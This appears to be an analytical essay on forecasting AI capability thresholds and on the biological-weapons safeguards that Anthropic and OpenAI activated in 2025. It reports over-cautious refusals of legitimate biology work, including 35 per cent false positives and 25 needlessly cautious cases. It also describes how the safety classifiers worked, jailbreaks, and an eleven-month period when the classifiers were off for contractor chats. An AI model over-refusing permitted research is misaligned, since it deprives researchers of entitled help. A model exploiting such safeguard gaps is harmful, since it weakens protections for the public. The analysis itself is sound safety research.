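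A single crossing can't show whether a forecaster has skill. Suppose the evidence supports a 30 per cent chance that a model crosses some threshold this year, and a careful forecaster says 30 per cent while a reckless one says 90. If the model crosses the threshold, the careful forecaster gets a Brier score (the squared error, so lower is better) of 0.49 and the reckless one gets 0.01. Over many such questions the careful forecaster would average 0.21 and the reckless one 0.57, but there aren't many thresholds, and models cross each of them only once.

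### A panel on epidemics and AI

The best-known forecast of when AI would match expert virologists comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. More than three-quarters of the experts had a doctorate, and 27 of the 46 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

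The researchers first asked participants for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then described 13 things that AI might be able to do. For each one, participants estimated the probability again, supposing that a test in early 2026 had shown that AI could do it.

One of the 13 was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems. The median expert thought this would raise the yearly risk from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*, a blog post that draws on the full study, also gives the superforecasters' medians:

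| What participants had to suppose | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular about AI | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| AI helps 10% of non-experts make influenza virus, writes plausible attack plans, and helps non-experts get the DNA nine times in ten | 2.3% | 3% |

The institute describes the two groups' results as similar. They are similar for the practical help in the last row, where both groups expected the risk to rise nearly eightfold. But the experts thought a match on the virology test would multiply the risk by five, while the superforecasters thought it would less than double it. The groups in the malware pilot had disagreed on much the same question, which was how well a model's success on a test predicts its usefulness to a criminal.

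When participants supposed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts' median estimate was 1.25 per cent, slightly lower than for a good score on the virology test. This is odd, because enabling non-experts to make a virus seems at least as alarming as a good test score. The difference may be noise, since there were only 46 experts. Or participants may have taken an early match on the test as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in general, and raised their estimates.

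The researchers also asked participants to estimate the risk with two safeguards added to the scenario in which half of non-experts can make influenza. AI companies would keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and the law would require companies that synthesise DNA to screen customers and orders. With both in place, the median estimate fell from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent, which removes about nine-tenths of the added risk.

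A separate estimate gives similar medians but shows how uncertain they are. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modelled attacks by individuals and very small groups. If AI enabled another 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the 1.0 per cent figure runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent, and its lower end is the same as the central estimate without AI. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and put the rise at 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute helped to run this review, so the two sets of results aren't fully independent.

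### At least five years early

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, built the virology test with the Center for AI Safety. The test has 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems in a virology laboratory. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, virologists with doctorates wrote and checked the questions, and designed them to be hard to answer with a web search. Many of the questions depend on tacit knowledge that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down.

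Virologists who had internet access and answered questions in their own areas averaged 22.1 per cent on the test. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent, and *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that it beat 94 per cent of the virologists on questions matched to each one's specialty. A separate study, *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025), tested 27 models ten times each on the text-only part of the test. Again, o3 did about twice as well as the experts.

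The panel was asked about the best of five teams, so its forecast wasn't quite about beating individual virologists. After the survey, the institute and SecureBio measured how well teams do and found that o3 already matched a top team.

Participants answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME, and the median participant expected AI to match expert virologists after 2030. SecureBio published its scores for o3 in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, so the median forecast was wrong by at least five years. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, while the survey was open. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that models had begun to surpass individual experts about a year before the results came out. A developer who relied on the median forecast and allowed two years to build safeguards would have started in 2029 or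 later.

A median date isn't enough to calculate a Brier score. A forecaster whose median was 2031 might have given a crossing in 2025 a probability of 1 per cent or 15 per cent, for a Brier score of 0.98 or 0.72. Both scores are bad, but a 15 per cent chance would have been a reason to prepare.

Some of the error may have come from misjudging how well virologists would score rather than how fast AI would improve. The panel had to predict when AI would reach a human score that nobody had yet measured. A participant who thought a top team would get 80 per cent of the questions right would expect a later date than one who knew that the average virologist would get 22 per cent.

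### The opposite mistake about the laboratory

If experts had simply underestimated AI, they should also have underestimated how much it helps people at the bench. A later survey found the reverse. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to forecast the result of a laboratory trial in which novices tried three tasks involved in making a virus, with or without AI models from mid-2025. These were the median forecasts and the results:

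| | Novices with the internet only who finish all three tasks | Novices who also have AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

All three groups expected AI to help, but the trial detected no benefit. The forecasts from virologists, who know the work best, were furthest from the result. This ranking is uncertain because only 17 virologists gave forecasts. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the three groups kept the same order in just over three-quarters of the samples.

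Experts expected AI to do well on the written test much later than it did, and to be useful in the laboratory sooner than it was. The surveys had different participants, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, misjudging the general pace of AI would normally push both forecasts in the same direction. Participants more likely misjudged how test scores relate to practical help. SecureBio's results were public by the time of the laboratory forecasts, and some participants may have assumed that a model that outscored virologists on a written test would also be a good laboratory coach. In SecureBio's own *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write that how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk "remains an open question".

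The later survey also casts doubt on the fivefold increase in risk. Before learning the trial's result, participants put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 per cent. The earlier experts had given the same figure without assuming anything about AI, but had raised it to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the virologists, which it had done by the time of the later survey. The new participants may have been less worried people, or they may have given companies credit for safeguards introduced since the first survey. People may also overstate how much a hypothetical result would alarm them. TIME reported that the institute planned to question the original experts again, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

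The 0.3 per cent figure is the median of a very wide range of estimates. A quarter of the later participants put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. The 15 people who had forecast the trial's result most accurately had a median of 0.18 per cent, not far from everyone else's, so accuracy about the trial was little help in choosing between the estimates. After participants saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts, their estimates moved much closer together and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. This gives some support to the view that better evidence can reduce disagreement, although participants may also have moved towards the group.

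### Forecasting what a company will declare

Another way to test forecasters is to ask when a company will say that a model has crossed one of its thresholds. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, did this in a survey of 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the questions. Four asked whether OpenAI would report a higher level of risk by the end of 2025 under its 2023 framework, which had four levels from low to critical.

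Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median forecasts and the outcomes. The Brier scores in the last column follow from them:

| Risk area | Rise in question | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
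| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The three scores average 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50 per cent to every question. Without the question on biological and similar weapons, they would average 0.14, which is respectable.

Whether that question should count is debatable. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve the question as ambiguous because the new framework tracked these weapons differently. In July, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT Agent "High" under the new rules, and the organisers eventually recorded a "yes". The same forecasts would look much better if the organisers had kept to their earlier plan, so the forecasters' apparent skill depends on whether the old and new thresholds, which are worded differently, are treated as the same.

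A model can also receive a high rating without being found dangerous. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to Epoch AI, the later GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could give non-experts this kind of help, and some had expected OpenAI to be reluctant to report it.

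The same people were better at forecasting test scores. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40 per cent and the best model scored 40.7. On RE-Bench, which measures AI research skills, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They were least accurate on Cybench, the hacking puzzles from the cyber-risk studies, where they forecast 62 per cent and the best model scored 82.

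Some forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer. Across the survey's five benchmarks, about 81 per cent of these ranges contained it, which is almost perfect calibration. The share varied from 70 per cent for Cybench to 87 per cent for a software benchmark. However, all the ranges for a given benchmark were checked against the same result, so the 684 ranges are closer to five independent tests.

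Smaller groups had similar trouble forecasting OpenAI's biological rating. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI* (2024) records that in January 2025 six forecasters put the chance of a "High" rating that year at 27 per cent, and nine later put it at 40 per cent. Forecasting AI Futures found a forecast of 65 per cent for the same question after GPT-5 came out, although OpenAI had already given ChatGPT Agent the rating in July. The remaining doubt was presumably about how the organisers would interpret the question.

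*Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, a market on Manifold, where people bet play money, had the same difficulty. Traders bet on whether Anthropic would announce "without hedging" that a model was at ASL-3, the safety level that called for its stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on these safeguards for Claude Opus 4 but said it hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. The market's probability reached 89 per cent. Its creator was about to settle it as "yes" but held off when another user pointed out the hedge. Traders could therefore lose their bets even if they knew everything Anthropic had said about the model. Forecasting AI Futures later recorded 37 per cent for a question with the same wording.

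### Who decides the outcome

The companies have an advantage in forecasting their own declarations. Before o3's release in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to make known biological threats. It repeated the warning in June and gave the "High" rating in July. It also warned in advance about cyberattacks, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' score on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November, and in December it said it was planning as though each new model could reach "High". By April 2026 it had rated GPT-5.5 at that level.

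These forecasts gave a few months' useful notice, but they are hard to score because OpenAI chose the tests, interpreted them and announced the result. A company that has publicly predicted its model will cross a threshold may find it easier to declare that it has. Another company might delay a declaration to avoid the cost, and outside forecasters who had judged the model correctly would then score badly.

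A negative outcome is no easier to interpret. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus users whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. The answer was "no" for all three. That could mean that the models were safe, that the tests missed dangerous capabilities, or that a company found them and didn't pause.

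Forecasts of later declarations come mostly from a handful of people. On Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025), one forecaster expected OpenAI to report a "Critical" level for cyber in April 2027. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it couldn't rule this level out, and announced the next month that Astra had reached it, about seven months earlier than forecast. On Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025), two people expected Anthropic to reach its lower level for AI research in August 2027 and its higher one in February 2028. Anthropic abolished the lower level in February 2026. That November it declared that its rewritten acceleration threshold had been met, 15 months before the date forecast for the higher level. In *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, a thinly traded play-money market, the probability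 falls from 50 per cent by one date in 2028 to 48 per cent by a later one, which is inconsistent because anything that happens by the earlier date has also happened by the later one.

FutureSearch's more elaborate forecast, *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, gave a 78 per cent chance in November 2026 that Anthropic would make such a determination by 21 May 2027. Anthropic's prospectus didn't settle the question, because it named no model. The forecast relies heavily on when the next risk report is due and when Anthropic plans to introduce new monitoring. Its reasons for doubt include a newly public company's caution about liability and the chance that Anthropic will rename its levels. Someone could judge these procedural and corporate questions correctly while knowing little about what the models can do.

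### What a wrong date says about a threshold

The virology forecast was badly wrong, but that doesn't prove that the threshold was in the wrong place. Where the threshold belongs is mostly a question about biology and terrorism, not about how fast AI will progress. Biologists could be right that troubleshooting is what stops novices from making a virus, and still be wrong about how soon language models would learn to troubleshoot.

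This defence works better for the virology test alone than for the evidence as a whole. The people in AI Digest's survey followed AI closely and forecast most of its test scores well, yet they gave the biological rating only a 30 per cent chance. That was a single question, though, and a 30 per cent forecast doesn't confidently rule out the rating. The defence is weaker for the laboratory forecasts, because they were about how much AI helps novices, which is what the biological thresholds describe. Those forecasters misjudged the capability itself, expecting a success rate of 27 per cent when the result was 5 per cent.

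Developers who can't rely on forecast dates can test their models more often and build safeguards early, though they then pay for some safeguards before they need them.

The scoring rule also affects how good the forecasters look. Suppose a model crosses a threshold at the end of 2025. Forecaster A had given a 30 per cent chance to that date and 70 per cent to the end of 2040. Forecaster B had given 20 per cent to the end of 2025 and 80 per cent to the end of 2027. On whether the crossing happens by the end of 2025, A has the better Brier score, 0.49 against 0.64. But B expected the crossing within about two years, and most people who have to build safeguards would have found B's forecast more useful.

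The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes this into account by adding up the Brier scores for every possible deadline:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

Here F(t) is the forecaster's probability that the crossing happens by time t, and H(t) is 0 before the actual crossing and 1 afterwards. Forecaster A is wrong by 0.7 for 15 years and scores 15 × 0.49, or 7.35. Forecaster B is wrong by 0.8 for two years and scores 2 × 0.64, or 1.28. Lower scores are again better, so B now does much better than A.

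In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a reversal of this kind in forecasts by language models. They had about 28 models predict how a computer strategy game would develop, and compared the models' accuracy with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the longest forecasts, more capable models did better by the Brier score (a correlation of 0.45) and worse by the CRPS (−0.42). The more capable models tended to predict that rapid growth would continue, and when it stopped, their highest estimates were far too high, an error that a yes-or-no question with a single cut-off hardly penalises.

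Merrill and colleagues tested AI models, not human experts, so their result doesn't show that the virology panel was better or worse than it seemed. But it does mean researchers comparing biologists with superforecasters, or companies with outsiders, should choose the scoring rule before they know the outcome. There is a good case for scoring threshold forecasts over the whole range of dates, because a developer needs to know whether a forecast was wrong by two years or by 15.

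## Biological weapons safeguards switched on as a precaution in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new safeguards to stop it from helping anyone make a biological weapon. OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies acted as a precaution, as neither had established that its model was over its risk threshold. Enough evidence has come out since to ask whether they were right.

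### What Anthropic knew about Claude Opus 4

A model crossed Anthropic's threshold if it could give people with a basic technical education significant help with biological and similar weapons. Anthropic didn't need proof that a model had crossed this threshold to apply its ASL-3 safeguards. According to the company's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the safeguards also applied if it had not yet determined that a model was far enough below the threshold.

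Most of the company's tests were therefore "rule-out" tests, where a low score shows that a model is below the threshold. "Rule-in" tests, where a high score shows that a model has crossed the threshold, are harder to build and usually need human volunteers. A model can score too high to be ruled out without passing a rule-in test, which is roughly what happened with Opus 4.

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial that Anthropic described in the model's system card. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a list of the steps involved.

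| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had two cut-offs for this trial. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and one of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, so a literal reading would have cleared it, but Anthropic decided that this was too close to 2.8 to rule out significant risk.

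That was sensible, because the trial was far too small to tell the two figures apart. The Opus 4 group would have reached an uplift of 2.8 by averaging 70 per cent instead of 63. If the "± 13%" describes the spread among individuals, and each group had nine people, a rough 95 per cent interval for the uplift runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If it is instead a margin of error, the interval is wider.

With this control group, the trial could never have shown an uplift of 5, the upper cut-off. The internet-only group averaged 25 per cent, so even perfect plans from the Opus 4 group would have scored only 4 times as high. The trial could therefore only clear a model or leave it in doubt.

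Anthropic's other tests pointed in different directions:

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, done by the model alone | Under 50% rules the danger out, over 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| SecureBio's virology test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as was the previous model |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Beats experts on at least 27 | Beat them on 17 (previous model: 18) |
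| Designing DNA that is usable and evades suppliers' screening | Manages both for at least one virus | Never managed both |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Opus 4 scored higher on one of the virology tasks than the threshold meant to confirm the danger. It did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions, though Anthropic thought the human marking was unreliable. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that some outside testers found the model qualitatively different from any they had tried. But every participant in the uplift trial, with or without AI, made at least one critical mistake in their plan.

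The company also had a small laboratory result from 2024, which it disclosed in September 2025 in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* Eight people had tried some basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude's help and some without. Claude made no visible difference, but both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier to novices than many people believed, though a sample of eight is too small to support a firm conclusion.

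Anthropic couldn't say that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold because its tests gave conflicting results and the most realistic of them went only as far as a written plan. It was also unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift.

### What OpenAI knew about ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) also states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI argued that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that enough new improvements could together push a model over it, even if each looked minor.

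ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family as o3, but it can also browse the web, run code and operate a computer. It scored no higher than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It was better than they were at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but worse than the median scientist with a doctorate. SecureBio found that it performed about as well as o3 on most tasks and better on those that required combining many sources. Of ten questions that required a thorough literature search, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

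AI Lab Watch, in *ChatGPT Agent*, likewise judged that the model performed much like o3, which OpenAI had released in April without a "High" rating. That makes the timing of the rating look odd. If capability was rising in small steps, the exact threshold was a convention, and OpenAI could have defended applying the rating in April or July about equally well.

OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend several hours with a version of the model that didn't refuse requests. The experts thought the model would be most useful to people who already had laboratory experience. It still gave wrong details that could make a semi-experienced attacker waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

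In a separate exercise, people with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on making abrin (a plant toxin) or anthrax, one with ordinary search engines and the other with ChatGPT agent as well. On abrin, the average score was 50.5 per cent with the agent and 44.7 per cent without it. On anthrax, it was 36.9 per cent with the agent and 37.8 per cent without it. OpenAI had designed the exercise to detect only a large effect, and it found none. The participants used a pre-release version with safeguards, so the result doesn't show whether the model was unable to help or refused to.

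NTI's *Risky Business*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised OpenAI's decision to act without definitive evidence. Better test scores might not have helped much. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly overtaken human experts on most of the published multiple-choice tests. Once every new model beats the experts, a test can't show which model crossed the risk threshold.

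### The safeguards and their price

Anthropic's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. The company also paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers, and introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights, so that copying such a large file would take a long time.

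OpenAI used a fast filter to pick out conversations about biology, then a slower reasoning model to check whether each response was safe to show. It also trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed practical help with risky biology in general, which includes some work on vaccines and medicines. OpenAI said it would ban people who tried to make a biological threat and might report extreme cases to the police.

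The safeguards also burdened legitimate researchers. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's second stage caught 84 per cent of the dangerous material, but 35 per cent of what it flagged was harmless. Expert testers also reported 25 cases in which the product was needlessly cautious. Anthropic accepted that some false positives were inevitable and described the extra computation as "moderate", but gave no figure for either. It let vetted organisations apply for exemptions, and OpenAI was preparing a similar scheme.

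Neither document estimates how much legitimate research the safeguards delayed. The harm from a false alarm, one of the two quantities needed to decide how cautious to be, is therefore mostly guesswork, although it is very likely far smaller than the harm from a pandemic.

### What happened in a real laboratory

The best later evidence comes from the laboratory trial whose result the forecasters had misjudged. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran between June and August 2025. It began a month after Anthropic's decision and was still running when OpenAI made its own. Anthropic helped fund it through the Frontier Model Forum.

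The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The models included Claude Opus 4 and o3. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions beyond the goal of each task. They had to find a method and pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained wrong ones.

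The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Together they resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was finishing the middle three tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by about two and a half. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the direction of the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few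 successes would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

Some results suggest a small benefit from AI. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pools all five tasks, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

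The AI models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The group with AI found it less helpful in the eighth week than in the second.

Anthropic had called an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable, and the top of the trial's interval is just below that. The comparison is fair in one respect, because Anthropic derived its cut-offs from an analysis of real-world risk before applying them to its written trial. The control group used the internet without AI, which is also close to OpenAI's baseline of the tools available in 2021. So the trial is evidence that models like these had not crossed either threshold, though only just.

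The result is also incomplete evidence. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry a single project from start to finish. They had four hours of training in using AI and could work only during the sessions, while a determined attacker might persist for a year. Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst case.

A trial on computers had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code with or without AI. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17, or about 3.4 times. The published figure of 4.16 times (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds. But on long virology tasks, novices with AI scored 53 per cent and those without it 58, which is no real difference. AI evidently gave novices better answers, but it isn't clear that this brought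 them much closer to making a working virus.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers cases of attempted misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. According to WDBO (2026), they include unnamed people who tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, and a request for help making a virus more harmful. Some people evidently ask for the kind of help that the safeguards are meant to prevent. But these requests came months after the 2025 decisions and don't show how much Claude Opus 4 could have helped.

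### Eleven months without classifiers

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers hadn't run on any of its chats with outside contractors, whom it pays to talk to its models and rate the answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with the new safeguards, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The problem was unrelated to where Anthropic had set the risk threshold.

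The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had hired these workers, often with little screening, and Anthropic concluded that a would-be attacker could probably have got one of the jobs.

Anthropic then had one of its models search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found a few that were potentially dual-use but no clear misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real risk, partly because most conversations were short. It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that there are other failures it doesn't know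 about.

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The gap in the safeguards was open at the time, and the company hadn't considered contractors as a possible route. In August it changed the February rating to "low". This corrected the risk verdict but didn't change the threshold or the decision to switch on the safeguards. A study that compared only verdicts with capabilities would have missed the problem, because a company can correctly decide to switch on safeguards and still leave some users without them.

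The gap also provides limited evidence of what people do when the classifiers are off. If none of 50,000 people tried to build a weapon, the true rate is probably below about 1 in 17,000 (at 95 per cent confidence). Among 100 million users, that would still allow up to 6,000 attempts. Contractors who chat for pay also aren't a random sample of users, and they are even less representative of terrorists.

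### A threshold that moved

A review of the 2025 decisions also has to use the threshold's 2025 wording. The threshold then covered radiological and nuclear weapons too, while Anthropic's 2026 policy lists only chemical and biological ones. The larger change was to the threshold for novel weapons, which used to be about whether a model could give significant help and is now about whether it could replace scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may give significant help to the relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold, so the same models might well have crossed the old one.

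TheZvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the new test reasonable as a main scenario but worries that it ignores other routes to a novel weapon. TheZvi also expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and wants a much higher bar for such changes. The rewording doesn't affect Opus 4, which was subject to the threshold for known weapons, because that threshold still refers to significant help. But a reviewer who applied the 2026 rules for novel weapons to an earlier model could clear it without learning anything new about its capabilities.

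### Judging a decision after the result is known

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the outcome depended on luck. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a doctor decides to operate on a man with a heart condition, although 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. Students rated the doctor's thinking as better when they read that the man had survived than when he had died, although they knew everything the doctor had known and the odds were the same in both versions. Most of those asked agreed that the outcome shouldn't count, but it influenced them anyway. People could make the same mistake about the safeguards of 2025, which look foolish after a disappointing result for AI in the laboratory trial but would have looked wise after an attack.

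Hindsight bias, a related error, leads people to overestimate how predictable a result was. In a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, people who learned how a little-known historical conflict had ended thought they would have considered that ending likely all along. The researchers who planned the Active Site trial assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish, so they did not foresee that chatbots wouldn't teach novices to work in a laboratory, though that may now seem predictable. Predictions written down before a result are the best protection against this bias, since nobody can revise them from memory.

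The remaining obstacle is harder to remove, because a safeguard that works prevents the event that would have shown it was necessary. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model without safeguards has a 10 per cent chance of leading to an attack within a year. After a year without an attack, the probability that the model is dangerous should fall from 50 per cent to about 47. If safeguards prevent nine-tenths of attacks, it should fall only to 49.7. Because attacks are rare, a year without one is weak evidence that the model is safe, and good safeguards make that evidence weaker.

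Trials with the safeguards switched off partly avoid this problem. They can show what a novice could have done with a model's help, but not whether anyone would have tried.

### The two decisions, then and now

Anthropic's decision was sound on the evidence available in May 2025. One test result was above the level meant to rule the danger in, the uplift trial couldn't rule it out, and the policy called for safeguards in cases of doubt. Even someone who thought missing a real danger was only nine times as bad as a false alarm would have needed to be 90 per cent sure that the model was below the threshold to leave the safeguards off, and nothing in the system card supports that much confidence. The cut-offs didn't settle the question, because Opus 4 was below the uplift trial's lower limit but above a virology task's upper one, so the company had to rely on its overall judgement.

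OpenAI had less evidence that this model was more capable than earlier ones. Its best argument was that several small improvements could add up to a dangerous one. That is reasonable, but it would also have justified acting in April. The rating was still defensible, since OpenAI had spent more than a year preparing the safeguards and the quiz results couldn't show that the model was harmless without them.

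Both triggers now look more like false alarms than they did at the time. Claude Opus 4 was in the laboratory trial, and the best estimate is that models of its generation helped novices modestly. The evidence for ChatGPT agent is less direct because the trial used o3, a close relative. The trial can't settle either case, and a larger one might not either, because neither company had defined what it meant by "significant" or "meaningful" help. Even if the true uplift were known to be exactly 1.42 times, people would still disagree about whether it qualified.

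Even if both were false alarms, they gave the companies some time to prepare. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* gives GPT-5, a stronger successor, the same rating a few weeks later, when the safeguards already existed. Anthropic had said that it wanted to practise before it needed to, and it found the contractor gap while it still judged its models to be low risk, although finding the gap took eleven months.

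Anthropic had also said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. By February 2026, the most capable model it offered without them was still Claude Sonnet 4, which it had released alongside Opus 4.

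## Claude Mythos Preview: a model held back without a cyber threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI both activated biological safeguards in 2025 under thresholds they had written in advance. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at hacking. This was a much stronger step, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require it. The company had removed cyberattacks from the policy six weeks earlier. OpenAI had a written cyber threshold, which it first applied in February 2026, so the two companies offer a rough comparison between deciding with a threshold and deciding without one.

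### How the cyber category disappeared

Anthropic's October 2024 policy listed "Cyber Operations" among the abilities that "require significant investigation", according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines the category as the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. The company thought this ability could pose serious risks, but wrote that the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present".

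Anthropic held off on setting a cyber threshold because defenders can also use a model's hacking skills to find and fix flaws, so stronger safeguards might turn out to be unnecessary by the time models had these skills. It saw no clear reason to expect defences against biological weapons to improve in the same way as models became more capable. In the meantime, it promised to test its models' cyber skills, consult experts and consider giving the most capable models to selected users first.

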